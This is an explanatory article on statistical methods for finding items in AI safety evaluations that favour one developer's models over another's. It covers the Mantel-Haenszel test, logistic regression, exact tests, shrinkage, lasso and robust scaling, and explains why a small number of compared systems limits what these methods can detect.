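# Detecting problematic items in AI safety evaluations when only a few systems are compared

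## How an evaluation item can favour one group of systems

A safety evaluation of an AI model consists of a set of prompts or tasks and a rule for scoring the model's response to each one. Many of the prompts ask for something harmful, such as working malware, and the model passes if it refuses. Each prompt or task is an *item*, and each model evaluated is a *system*. Evaluators usually publish one number per system, the share of items it passed, and people who buy, regulate or study models use that number to compare systems.

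Comparing systems assumes that each item works the same way for every system, but some items may not. A prompt may be easier to pass for one developer's models than for equally safe models from another developer, or easier in English than in another language. Researchers who study tests of people call this *differential item functioning* (DIF). They have had standard statistical methods for finding it since the 1980s, but they developed those methods for groups of hundreds of test-takers. An AI evaluation may have ten models per developer, or only one, which raises the question of how far evaluators can trust a statistical result that flags a single item.

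### Three ways for an item to go wrong

Every evaluation produces a table with a row for each system, a column for each item and a result in each cell. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, treats this *response matrix* as the structure common to all AI evaluation. The invented matrix below shows results for six systems, three from developer A and three from developer B, on four of a hundred items. A 1 is a pass.

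| System | Passes on the other 96 items | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A2 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A3 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B1 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B3 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Item 2 works as an item should: the safer systems pass it and the less safe ones fail.

All the systems pass item 1, so it does not distinguish between them. Such items have no effect on a ranking, and whole datasets can stop distinguishing between systems in the same way. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which argues for publishing results item by item, gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of toxic output. By 2023 the test could no longer separate several versions of GPT, but safety researchers were still using it after 2024.

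The safest systems fail item 3 and the least safe pass it, which suggests a scoring mistake. The answer key may list a harmless request as harmful, so that a system loses the point for answering sensibly, or the grader may mistake a polite refusal for compliance. Jiang and colleagues recommend being suspicious of any item whose score is weakly or negatively related to the score on the rest of the test. Such statistics can uncover wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording and grading bugs, according to the textbook's closing chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*.

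Item 4 shows DIF because, at every level of overall safety, the system from developer A passes and its counterpart from developer B fails. A check that ignored the developers would miss this pattern. Passes on item 4 are unrelated to the score on the other 96 items, so the item would look like random noise. A DIF test, however, would not flag item 3, because its faulty key hurts both developers equally. An evaluator therefore needs both kinds of check to catch bad items, and a clean result from one is no evidence that an item would pass the other.

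### Why a gap in average scores is not DIF

Suppose that developer A's three systems had passed 90, 90 and 70 of the other items, and developer B's had passed 70, 50 and 50. Systems need a score of about 70 on those items to pass item 2, so all three A systems would pass it but only one B system would. The item does not favour developer A, because the A system and the B system that scored 70 both pass. The gap arises because A's systems are safer in this example. Psychometricians call such a difference *impact*. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) separates it from DIF by the need to "compare the comparable", which here means comparing systems with the same score on the other items.

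Two groups of systems can have very different average pass rates even when no item is found to favour either group. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Models available only through their developers' services passed 77.6% of the items on average, while models with downloadable weights passed 50.7%. After comparing models with similar overall performance and correcting for the number of items tested, the study found no item that differed significantly between the two groups. Equal averages don't rule out items that favour one group, since items favouring different groups can cancel out in the total.

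A *flag* is a statistical signal that an item may have DIF, but it does not establish that the item is unfair. Suppose developer B trained its models with special care on chemical weapons. Items on that subject would then favour B's models over developer A's models of the same overall safety, and the evaluator would have learned something true about both developers. Briggs, in the teaching tutorial *Differential Item Functioning*, therefore treats DIF as necessary but not sufficient for calling an item biased, because somebody must also read the item and explain the difference.

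### Ability, difficulty and two forms of DIF

"Equally safe overall" needs a definition before anyone can test for DIF. *Item response theory* (IRT) supplies one. It assigns each system $i$ an *ability* $\theta_i$, its standing on whatever the evaluation measures, which here is usually the tendency to respond safely. It assigns each item $j$ a difficulty $b_j$ on the same scale. In the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, the chance that the system passes the item depends only on the distance between the two:

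$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time, and a system one unit above passes 73% of the time. The two-parameter model multiplies the distance $\theta_i-b_j$ by a *discrimination* $a_j$. With a discrimination of 2, a system one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time and a system one unit below passes 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%, so the item barely distinguishes between them.

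Both models become simpler on the scale of log odds. The odds of a pass are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, and their natural logarithm is measured in *logits*. In the two-parameter model the log odds are just $a_j(\theta_i-b_j)$, a straight line in ability. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the statistical methods, define DIF by letting that line differ between groups. At ability $\theta$ the difference in log odds between the second group and the first is

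$$\Delta_j(\theta)=\delta_j+\gamma_j\,\theta$$

When $\gamma_j$ is zero and $\delta_j$ is not, one group has the same advantage in log odds at every level of ability, which is called *uniform* DIF. When $\gamma_j$ differs from zero, the DIF is *non-uniform*, and the advantage grows, shrinks or switches groups along the scale. For example, if $\delta_j=0$ and $\gamma_j=0.5$, the second group is ahead by one logit among very safe systems, at $\theta=2$, and behind by one logit among unsafe ones, at $\theta=-2$. A long cover story around a harmful request could have this kind of effect if it fooled one developer's weaker models but not its stronger ones. The difference might vanish when averaged over all systems. Briggs describes non-uniform DIF as a case of crossing curves, but Wallin and Huang point out that the curves need not cross within the range of abilities that matters.

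A fixed advantage in log odds adds fewer passes when the pass rate is already high. An advantage of one logit raises a pass rate of 50% to 73%, but a pass rate of 95% only to 98%. On safety items that nearly every system passes, even strong differential item functioning (DIF) therefore changes very few results.

### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, with twelve systems

The best-known test for DIF does without an IRT model. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied a method that pools several two-by-two tables into one measure of association. The analyst sorts the systems into bands of similar ability and, within each band, counts passes and fails for both groups. Write $p_s$ and $f_s$ for the passes and fails of group A in band $s$, $p'_s$ and $f'_s$ for those of group B, and $n_s$ for the number of systems in the band. The pooled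 odds ratio is

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_s p_s f'_s/n_s}{\sum_s f_s p'_s/n_s}$$

A value of 1 means that systems of similar ability have the same odds of passing the item, whichever group they belong to. A value above 1 means the item favours group A.

Now take twelve systems, six in each group, and split them into two bands.

| Ability band | A passes | A fails | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
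| Low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| High | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The low band adds $2\times2/6$ to the numerator and $1\times1/6$ to the denominator. The high band adds $3\times1/6$ to the numerator and nothing to the denominator, because group A has no fails there. The pooled ratio is $7/6$ divided by $1/6$, which is 7, so group A's odds of passing appear to be seven times those of comparable systems in group B.

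If one of the group A systems in the high band failed instead, the sums would become $6/6$ and $3/6$, and the ratio would drop to 2. If the high band stayed the same and group A's one failing system in the low band passed, the denominator would be zero and the ratio would have no finite value. Changing one answer out of twelve can thus move the ratio from 7 to 2 or to infinity.

The usual effect-size scale does not show this fragility. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) converts the odds ratio into units called delta, with $\Delta=-2.35\ln\hat\alpha$, so that equal advantages for either group have the same size and opposite signs. In Briggs's description of the scale, an absolute delta below 1 is negligible (category A), one between 1 and 1.5 is moderate (B), and one above 1.5 is large (C). Category C starts at an odds ratio of about 1.9, enough to raise a pass rate of 50% to 65%. A ratio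 of 7 gives an absolute delta of 4.6 and a ratio of 2 gives 1.6, so both versions of the example count as large.

ETS also sets a condition about statistical certainty, which people who borrow the scale can easily leave out. A short reference note, *Differential Item Performance by Mantel-Haenszel*, gives the condition in logits. An effect must exceed 0.43 logits by about two standard errors to reach category C, and exceed zero by about two standard errors to reach category B. The example's odds ratio of 7 equals 1.95 logits, with a standard error of about 1.6 under the customary formula. This is less than two standard errors above zero, so the full rule puts the item in category A, "negligible", despite the sevenfold difference in odds. Twelve systems are too few to estimate the effect precisely, and with a standard error this large, an item would need an odds ratio of nearly 40 to reach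 category C.

A simpler calculation leads to the same conclusion. If we keep the number of passes in each band fixed and assign the group labels at random, group A gets at least five of the eight passes, as it did in the table, 27.5% of the time. In the version with a ratio of 2, a result at least as favourable to group A occurs half the time.

With a large sample, the same statistic can detect a much smaller effect. Briggs analysed his own data from a 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 girls and 745 boys, whom he sorted into ten bands by total score. On one item the odds ratio was 1.86, far below 7 and just short of the large category, but the probability of such a result by chance was below one in ten thousand.

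### Logistic regression

Bands throw information away, because they treat the best and the worst system in a band as equals. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio also averages over the bands, and so it can miss non-uniform DIF. Logistic regression avoids both problems by modelling the log odds of a pass directly:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y_{ij}=1)}{1-P(Y_{ij}=1)}=\beta_0+\beta_1\theta_i+\beta_2G_i+\beta_3\theta_iG_i$$

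Here $G_i$ is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The analyst fits the model with ability alone, then adds the group, then the interaction of ability and group. The item shows uniform DIF if adding the group term improves the fit by more than chance would, and non-uniform DIF if adding the interaction does. For the mathematics item with the odds ratio of 1.86, Briggs found that the group term clearly improved the fit ($p=0.00002$) and the interaction did not ($p=0.96$).

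The extra detail requires more coefficients. With twelve systems, the full model estimates four coefficients from twelve pass-or-fail results. In the example above, with the two bands as the measure of ability, all three group A systems in the high band pass, so their best-fitting pass rate is 100%. That rate is infinite on the log-odds scale, so the interaction has no finite estimate. Analysts can add a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero and keeps them finite, but then the size of the estimate depends partly on the penalty.

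### What the systems are matched on

All of these tests compare systems of equal ability, but ability can't be observed directly. The analyst has to use a *matching score* instead, which can be the total number of passes, the *rest score* (the total without the item under study), or an ability estimate from an IRT model. All three normally come from the evaluation whose items are under suspicion.

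This circularity can make fair items look biased. For example, an evaluation might have seven fair items and three unfair ones that every system in group A passes and every system in group B fails, regardless of ability. A group A system that scores 7 has passed the three unfair items and four fair ones, while a group B system that scores 7 has passed all seven fair items. An analyst who treats the two as equally able will conclude that the fair items favour group B. The rest score excludes only the item under study, so it still includes at least two of the three unfair items.

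Matching on the total score is firmly justified in one special case, the Rasch model. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989) discusses Holland and Thayer's result that, under this model, an item with identical response curves in both groups has an odds ratio of 1 after suitable matching. Wallin and Huang explain that this is because the total score contains all the information about ability in the Rasch model. This is not true in the two-parameter model, so items free of DIF can appear to have it when the groups differ in ability.

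IRT methods have the same circularity in another form. To put two groups on one scale, the analyst chooses *anchor items* and assumes that they work identically in both groups. Wallin and Huang give an example with five Rasch items, where the first three are fair and the last two favour the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If the analyst picks the fifth item as the anchor, it is fair by assumption. The three fair items then appear to disadvantage the second group by 0.8 logits each and the fourth item by 0.2, while the group's estimated average ability rises by 0.8. Both accounts predict exactly the same responses, so the analyst cannot tell from any amount of data how much of the difference between the groups comes from the items and how much from the systems.

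Some comparisons between items do not depend on the choice of anchor. The fourth and fifth items differ by 0.2 logits in either account, and the first three do not differ from one another. Such comparisons show whether two items behave differently relative to each other, but not which one is unfair. Identifying the unfair item requires an assumption, commonly that most items are fair. This works in the example, where the true median of the five effects is zero, so setting the median to zero recovers the true effects. If three of the five items had favoured the second group, the same rule would have flagged the wrong items. And if an automatic grader marked down one developer's style of refusal on every item, no score from within the evaluation could reveal it. Briggs calls this the fundamental problem of DIF analysis.

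The usual compromise is *purification*, in which the analyst runs the test, drops the flagged items from the matching score, and repeats until the set of flagged items stops changing. Wallin and Huang warn that a stable set does not prove that the remaining items are fair. With a dozen systems, one changed answer could also create or remove a flag that the next round relies on.

### Why systems are scarce and items are not

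A testing agency can recruit more test-takers when it needs them, but an AI evaluator can only test the models that exist, and few companies train large ones. Stewart and colleagues had 81 systems, but only OpenAI, with 21, and Anthropic, with 11, accounted for at least eight each.

Cost further reduces the number of systems that can be compared. Testing agents that browse websites or operate a computer over many steps requires a working environment for every attempt, and evaluators often lack the computing power to test every model on every item. Outsiders can also test a hosted model only while its developer offers it, and some evaluators release their prompts without the responses of individual systems. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists items but no responses for HarmBench, SafetyBench and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

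Items are easy to write, collect or generate. The lab's catalogue of 84 benchmarks contains more than 4.5 million items and about 6,700 entries for models and agents. In the safety category, CyBench has 8 systems and 40 hacking challenges, while BBQ, a test of social bias, has 7 systems and 58,492 questions. JailbreakBench has 18 rows for its 100 items, but those rows combine only four models with five attack methods.

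Adding items makes the ability estimates more precise and so improves the matching, provided that most of the items are fair. But it adds no data to the comparison on any particular item, which has only one pass or fail per system. With twelve systems, that comparison has twelve entries whether the evaluation has 40 items or 58,492.

Testing many items also raises the chance of a false alarm. At the usual 5% level, an evaluation with 400 perfectly fair items would produce about twenty flags. The standard remedy is to demand stronger evidence as the number of items rises, for instance by dividing the 5% by that number. In the twelve-system design, the most lopsided possible result is three passes in each band, all from the same group. Assigning the group labels at random would produce that pattern, in favour of one group or the other, once in 200 tries on average. If the 5% is divided by the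 number of items, an evaluation with more than ten items would therefore never produce a flag, even if an item favoured one group completely.

The twelve systems may provide fewer than twelve independent observations. Stewart and colleagues note that models from one developer share training pipelines, so their results are not independent. If three of the six systems in a group are closely related and inherited the same tendency to refuse, their three passes are closer to one observation than to three.

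## What tests of people showed about small groups

Psychometricians have studied how DIF methods cope with few test-takers, mostly by simulation. They invent people of known ability and items of known difficulty, make some items easier for one group (the faulty items), and generate a pass or fail for every person on every item. They then run a DIF test on many such datasets and measure its *power*, the share of faulty items it flags, and its *false-flag rate*, the share of fair items it flags. The false-flag rate should be 5% for a test at the 5% level.

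What counts as a small group varies widely in this research. Kaptur and Zhang (2024), in *Evaluating Four Methods for Detecting Differential Item Functioning in Large-Scale Assessments*, modelled their small groups on the Romanian and Kuwaiti students in an international mathematics test, about 326 from each country. Other researchers used as few as 30 or 50 people in total, which is still several times the number of systems in many AI comparisons.

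### Why simpler models do better

*Testing Differential Item Functioning in Small Samples* (Belzak, 2020) compared three methods for detecting DIF: logistic regression on total scores, the one-parameter IRT model and the two-parameter IRT model. The simulated answers came from a two-parameter model, so only the third method matched how the data were generated. Yet the two simpler methods had more power in small samples and still controlled the false-flag rate. Findings from real data on adolescent substance use were consistent with these results.

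The reason is the number of quantities to estimate. A two-parameter model of a 40-item test has 80 item parameters, before adding any for differences between groups, and a one-parameter model has about half as many. Logistic regression tests one item at a time for uniform DIF, using three coefficients. An estimate of how sharply an item discriminates will often be badly wrong if it is based on 30 people, and that error distorts the estimated difference between the groups. Assuming that all items discriminate equally also introduces error, but that error stays roughly the same whatever the sample size, while the noise from extra parameters grows as the sample shrinks.

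In large samples the trade-off can reverse, because estimates are precise enough for the test to flag the spurious DIF that the wrong assumption about discrimination creates when the groups differ in ability.

Small-sample corrections to the simple methods seem to add little. *Detecting Differential Item Functioning Using the Logistic Regression Procedure in Small Samples* compared the ordinary likelihood ratio test, which measures how much the group term improves the fit, with two refinements. One adds a penalty that removes a known bias from the coefficients. The other, the bootstrap, generates many artificial datasets to estimate how much the test statistic varies by chance. The ordinary test worked well even in the small samples, which suggests that the main difficulty is a lack of information rather than a faulty formula.

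### How many people the Mantel-Haenszel test needs

The Mantel-Haenszel test has the longest record in such simulations. Guilera, Gómez-Benito and colleagues (2007), in *Un meta-análisis del procedimiento Mantel-Haenszel en la detección del DIF*, pooled 376 simulated conditions from 11 articles and found an average power of 66%, although the two groups averaged about 750 people each. More than a third of those conditions used non-uniform DIF, which the test can miss. All the conditions that reached 80% power had at least 250 people in the reference group, usually the majority group, and at least 100 in the other.

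A rough formula shows why the numbers have to be so high. *Differential Item Functioning DIF Sample Size Nomogram*, a reference note for analysts who use the Rasch model, treats the comparison as an ordinary $t$-test between two groups of sizes $N_F$ and $N_R$. The smallest observed difference that reaches $p=0.05$ is then

$$D=t\,S\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_F}+\frac{1}{N_R}}$$

where $t$ is the critical value for the sample size and $S$ is the spread of a single observation, which the note sets at 1.88 logits after inspecting real data. The table applies the formula to several group sizes. The last column translates the difference into pass rates, for an item that comparable members of the other group pass half the time.

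| Group sizes | Smallest significant difference (logits) | Pass rate against 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 and 100 | 0.44 | 61% |
| 100 and 100 | 0.52 | 63% |
| 50 and 50 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 40 and 10 | 1.34 | 79% |
| 10 and 10 | 1.77 | 85% |
| 6 and 6 | 2.42 | 92% |
| 3 and 3 | 4.26 | 99% |

On the ETS scale, a difference of 0.64 logits counts as large. A difference that size can be detected with two groups of a hundred people, but with two groups of ten it would have to be almost three times as big. These figures are slightly optimistic, because the theoretical spread for a pass-or-fail item is at least 2 logits, and an item whose true difference equals the threshold will cross it in only about half of all samples.

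Kromrey and Parshall defended DIF analysis with far fewer people. Using samples split 80/20 between two groups, they concluded that statistical screening was worthwhile with as few as 50 people, ten of them in the smaller group, and that the Mantel-Haenszel test did best of the three indices they tried. But they judged the indices by the share of biased items caught. The formula above implies that a sample of this size can catch only items with a gap of at least 1.3 logits, so their conclusion is most plausible for large faults.

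Accepting more false flags is another way to gain statistical power. Muñiz, Fidalgo and Ferreres (2004), in *Utility of the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure for Detecting Differential Item Functioning*, simulated groups of 50 and 50, 100 and 50, 200 and 50, and 100 and 100 test takers. They recommend testing at the 20% level, which worked better than flagging items by the size of the odds ratio alone. At that level, a test of 40 fair items produces about eight false flags, which is sensible for a testing agency whose staff will read every flagged item, but a safety evaluation with 400 fair items would produce about 80.

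*DIF Detection With Small Samples* (Yu, Moses and colleagues, 2008), from the Educational Testing Service, describes samples below 200 as a challenge for DIF analysis and proposes *smoothing*. Small samples leave gaps and bumps in the number of people at each score, so the analyst fits a smooth curve that preserves the main features of the distribution, then runs the Mantel-Haenszel test on the smoothed counts. Fitting the curve requires a recognisable distribution, which ten systems with ten different scores hardly provide.

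### A low false-flag rate can be misleading

Small samples alone do not produce many false flags. In the review by Guilera and colleagues, the conditions with a false-flag rate below 5.5% included groups as small as 75 and 25. The average across all 775 conditions was 10.6%, about twice the intended rate. The rate rose with the proportion of faulty items and the gap in ability between the groups, and it rose slightly with group size.

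Contaminated matching scores may explain why more data can produce more errors. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* calls the resulting artefact *pseudo-DIF* and notes that the log odds ratios of the items in a scale add up to roughly zero, so a real fault in one item pushes the others in the opposite direction. A test with a sample of 1,000 can detect pseudo-DIF and wrongly flag fair items, but a test with a sample of 25 usually cannot. Finding few flags among a dozen systems is therefore little evidence that the matching score is sound, because the test would probably miss pseudo-DIF even if the score were contaminated.

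Methods also differ in how well they detect problematic items when groups are small. *DIF detection*, a note on work by Schulz and colleagues from 1989, describes items on which both the Mantel-Haenszel test and a Rasch procedure detected differences between men and women in groups of 1,000. When the researchers randomly cut the groups to 100, only the Rasch procedure still detected them.

### Exact tests and their smallest possible p-value

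The usual Mantel-Haenszel p-value relies on a large-sample approximation, while an exact test counts the possible outcomes. Suppose three systems from developer A all pass an item and three from developer B all fail it. If the developer made no difference, the three passes would be equally likely to fall on any of the 20 possible sets of three systems. Two of these sets give every pass to one developer, so the probability of a split this lopsided is 2/20, or 0.10. No split is more extreme, so no item, however unfair, can reach the 0.05 level with three systems from each developer.

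When there are too many arrangements to list, the analyst uses a permutation test, shuffling the group labels a few thousand times and counting how often the shuffled data are at least as extreme as the real data. The same floor applies, because more shuffles make the p-value more precise but cannot push it below the share of all arrangements that are at least as extreme as the real one.

The smallest possible p-value drops quickly as systems are added to both sides. It is 2/70, or 0.029, with four systems against four, and 2/924, or 0.002, with six against six. Testing many items requires more systems. If the evaluation has 100 items and the analyst divides the 5% threshold by 100, an item has to reach 0.0005, which takes at least eight systems on each side. A developer with a single system needs many more for comparison, because the smallest possible p-value is then one divided by the total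 number of systems. It takes 19 other systems for one item to reach 0.05, and 1,999 others for any of 100 items to reach the corrected threshold.

These are best cases, since they require an item that splits the groups perfectly, but on many safety items, most systems pass. If each developer has ten systems and an item has only four failures, all from developer B, the two-sided p-value is 0.087. Five failures, all from the same developer, are needed to get below 0.05.

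Exact tests of this kind hold the total number of passes fixed. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake note in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables* that unconditional tests, which let the total vary, generally have more power in small and moderate samples. If three systems are compared with three others and all pass with the same probability $p$, the chance of a perfect split in either direction is $2p^3(1-p)^3$. This peaks at 1/32, or 0.031, when $p=0.5$. An unconditional test can therefore flag a single item at the 5% level where a permutation test cannot. This result assumes that the six systems pass independently and are equally able. With two items, the corrected threshold is 0.025, which the unconditional test cannot reach either.

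A different kind of exact test accounts for ability by using the whole response matrix. Under the Rasch model, all matrices with the same total for each person and each item are equally likely. The analyst can generate these matrices by swapping results between people. If one person passes item 1 and fails item 2, and another does the reverse, exchanging their results on those two items leaves every total unchanged. Thousands of swaps produce random matrices to compare with the real one.

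*An Empirical Power Analysis of Quasi-Exact Tests for the Rasch Model* evaluated this approach with 30, 50, 100 and 200 people and tests of 5, 9 and 17 items, running 10,000 simulations for each design. Large faults in single items became detectable with about 50 or more people. With six systems, the method does not lower the smallest possible p-value in the simplest case, where all six have the same total score. Each set of three passing systems is again equally likely, so the smallest possible p-value is still 0.10.

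### Shrinking a noisy estimate

An analyst can also correct a noisy estimate by using what is known about other items. Zwick, Thayer and Lewis proposed this for the Mantel-Haenszel test in 1999, under the name *empirical Bayes*. Their method treats the true log odds ratios of the items as draws from a bell curve, called the *prior*. If the prior is centred on zero and has a spread of $\tau$, an observed log odds ratio $x$ with standard error $s$ leads to the estimate

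$$\hat x=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,x$$

The fraction is the weight given to the data. It is close to 1 when the standard error is much smaller than the spread of the prior, and close to 0 when the standard error is much larger.

The sevenfold odds in the twelve-system example correspond to an observed log odds ratio of 1.95. If the standard error is 1.3 and the prior spread is 0.4, the weight on the observed value is $0.16/(0.16+1.69)$, or 0.086, and the estimate shrinks to about 0.17. The odds ratio drops from 7 to 1.2. With the example's own standard error of about 1.6, the estimated log odds ratio would be 0.11.

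The correction also shows how little the data contributed. An analyst with this prior would have put the chance of a large effect, in either direction, at 11% before seeing any results and 13% afterwards. Reporting the shrunken estimate is more honest than reporting a sevenfold difference in odds, but an estimate near zero should not be taken as evidence that the item is fair, because it comes mostly from the prior.

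Under a prior with a spread of 0.4, about 95% of the items have true effects within 0.8 logits of zero, and effects of 2 or 3 logits practically never occur. That may suit a testing agency whose reviewers have already removed the worst items, but it suits a safety evaluation less well if a translation reverses the meaning of a prompt or the grader mistakes one developer's standard refusal for compliance. Such a fault could easily produce a difference of 3 logits, which the formula would shrink to 0.26. The estimate would be close to 3 only if the standard error were smaller. With a hundred times as many systems, the standard error would fall to 0.13 and the estimate would be 2.7.

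The analyst could choose a prior that allows for some broken items. For example, it could place one item in twenty in a separate class of faulty items with a spread of 2 logits and keep the old prior for the rest. An estimate of 1.95 with a standard error of 1.3 would then raise the probability that the item is faulty from 5% to just under 6%. This prior is better because it no longer rules out a serious fault, but the data are still too weak to detect one.

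An empirical Bayes analysis estimates the prior variance, $\tau^2$, from the evaluation itself, by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the observed log odds ratios across items. With the figures above, the observed variance should be about 1.85, of which 1.69 is noise and 0.16 is $\tau^2$. But with 40 items, the observed variance is uncertain by about 0.4, more than twice $\tau^2$. The estimate of $\tau^2$ will often be zero or negative, in which case every item shrinks to no DIF. Using 400 items reduces the uncertainty to about 0.13 if the items vary independently, but they may not, since the same few systems answer all of them.

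### Penalties for several small groups

AI evaluations often include several developers with a few systems each. Testing every pair of developers separately would use only a fraction of the data each time. Penalised estimation fits one IRT model to all the groups and charges a price for each difference between them. Write $\delta_{jg}$ for the advantage of group $g$ on item $j$, measured against a reference group. The analyst then maximises

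$$\ell-\lambda\sum_{j}\sum_{g}|\delta_{jg}|$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits, and $\lambda$ sets the price. At a very high price, all the differences are exactly zero and the model contains no DIF. As the analyst lowers the price, an item acquires a difference once the improvement in fit is worth the cost. A criterion that balances fit against complexity then selects the final value of $\lambda$, and the items with differences other than zero are the flagged ones. Statisticians call this form of penalty the *lasso*.

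No one has to name the anchor items in advance, because the items whose differences stay at zero serve as anchors. The method still makes the usual assumption that most items are fair, so it attributes a gap to the items only when a difference in ability can't explain it.

The choice of reference group can also affect the result. Suppose that an item has difficulty 0 for developer A and 0.5 for both B and C. If A is the reference, B and C both differ from it, and the penalty is $0.5+0.5=1$. If B is the reference, only A differs and the penalty is 0.5, so the model is more likely to keep the same pattern. Newer versions avoid this by penalising the difference between every pair of groups, which gives a penalty of 1 here regardless of the order of the developers. The pairwise penalty also lets the model use the other developers' results when it estimates an item's difficulty for a developer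 with three systems. The model gives that developer the same difficulty as the others unless its results clearly depart from theirs. This helps when the developer is typical but hides the fault when it is not, much as the prior does in shrinkage.

Simulations suggest that the lasso needs many respondents. *Identification of sources of DIF using covariates in patient-reported outcome measures* tested a lasso method on simulated health questionnaires. In one setting with 400 respondents and weak DIF, the method succeeded in only 5% of the datasets by the study's most lenient criterion. With medium DIF, it succeeded in 35% of the datasets with 400 respondents and 80% with 800. It almost never recovered the pattern of DIF perfectly in that setting.

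### Robust scaling without preset anchors

*Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (Halpin, 2024) treats faulty items as outliers. The analyst fits the IRT model separately in each group and compares each item's estimated difficulty between groups. If group B is one logit less able than group A, every fair item will look about one logit harder in group B, while a faulty item's difficulty will differ by some other amount.

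If six items have differences of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0 logits, their plain average is 1.33. An analyst who used that average as the common shift would see an unfair advantage for group B on each of the five fair items and would understate the fault in the sixth. A robust estimate starts from a value that outliers barely affect, such as the median, which is 1.0 here. It then gives each item a weight that falls with its distance from that value, measured in standard errors, and reaches zero beyond a cutoff. The analyst recalculates the weighted average, updates the weights and repeats until the result settles. In this example, the common shift stays at 1.0, the sixth item has a weight of zero, and its fault is the full 2.0 logits. The method flags exactly the items it gives zero weight, so the cutoff also sets the false-flag rate.

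As long as fewer than half of the items are faulty, they can shift the robust estimate only by a limited amount. Purification, by contrast, stops reliably controlling false flags once about a quarter of the items favour the same group, as Halpin notes. The robust estimate can still be wrong within its limit, and Halpin used simulations to examine what happens as the share of faulty items approaches half.

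Having more items does not help with the other requirement, that standard errors be small and accurate. The stated false-flag rate holds as the number of respondents grows, for a fixed set of items. With a hundred people in each group and the spread of 1.88 logits from the sample-size formula, the standard error of a difference is 0.27, and the faulty item lies more than seven standard errors from the rest. With six systems in each group, the standard error is 1.09. The same item is only 1.8 standard errors away, within the usual cutoff of 1.96, and the estimates for the fair items also scatter by about a logit. Six systems are also far too few to fit a two-parameter model separately to each group.

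### What carries over to AI systems

The lower limits on exact p-values apply to any kind of test-taker because they follow from counting. The argument for simple models should also apply to AI systems, and it gets stronger as groups shrink. An analyst with a dozen systems has good reason to start with a rest score and a test with few parameters, and to use the result to choose which items to read first. A lenient threshold suits that purpose if someone will read the items.

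The power figures are harder to apply to AI models, because they come from simulated people who answer independently of one another, and related models do not. Human testing has a milder version of this problem, since students at the same school tend to resemble one another. Patton, in *Comparing Three Multilevel Frameworks for the Detection of Differential Item Functioning*, simulated such clusters and found that an adjusted Mantel-Haenszel test did best on false flags and power.

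Adjustments for clustering need several clusters to estimate how similar the members of a cluster are. A comparison between open and closed models can provide them because each side includes several developers, although the effective sample size may be closer to the number of developers than to the number of systems. A comparison between two developers has only one cluster on each side. If all of developer B's systems descend from one base model, the results cannot show whether a difference comes from B's methods in general or from that model.

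A testing agency uses a few hundred people to learn how an item will work for thousands of others like them. An AI evaluator may have already tested every model that a developer offers, leaving only future models, which the developer may train differently. A significant result for today's systems is therefore weak evidence about future ones. However, an AI evaluator can give a system the same item repeatedly without the system remembering it, which is rarely possible with people. Repetition makes the estimate of each system's pass rate more precise, but it adds no new systems to the comparison.

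## Six chatbots, each run twenty times

An evaluator with only a few systems can run each one many times and count every run as a separate test-taker. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) did this in an education study, *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They looked for questions that are easier or harder for chatbots than for students of the same overall ability, so that teachers can design tests with cheating in mind. A safety evaluator with six systems could follow the same procedure, and the published results are detailed enough to check how well it worked.

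The researchers used two multiple-choice tests, a 22-question high school chemistry test that 931 students had taken and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam that more than 4,800 people had taken. They tested an older and a newer chatbot from each of three developers: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google. They gave each chatbot the test as a PDF, asked for a list of final answers, and did this 20 times in separate sessions. Skipped questions counted as wrong. This produced 120 answer sheets from "artificial students".

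They then reduced the larger group until there were ten students for every chatbot run. With 931 chemistry students, they could use fewer than 120 runs. The chatbot pass rates on the chemistry questions are all consistent with a total of 96 runs (0.479, for example, is 46 out of 96), and several are impossible with 120.

### How the two screens flag a question

The researchers matched students and chatbots on the rest score and removed students at scores where there were no chatbots to compare them with. Then they applied two screens to each question.

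The Mantel-Haenszel screen sorted the test-takers into up to four bands by rest score. It flagged a question if the p-value was below 0.05 and the pooled odds ratio was at least 1.5 in either direction. With 96 runs and 931 students, an odds ratio has to be about that large to reach significance on a question of medium difficulty, so the effect-size condition rules out few additional questions.

The logistic screen required the group term or the interaction to be significant at the 5% level. It also required the two together to raise a measure of fit, McFadden's $R^2$, by at least 0.035. This measure is

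$$R^2=1-\frac{\ell}{\ell_0}$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the model and $\ell_0$ is that of a model that gives everyone the same chance of passing.

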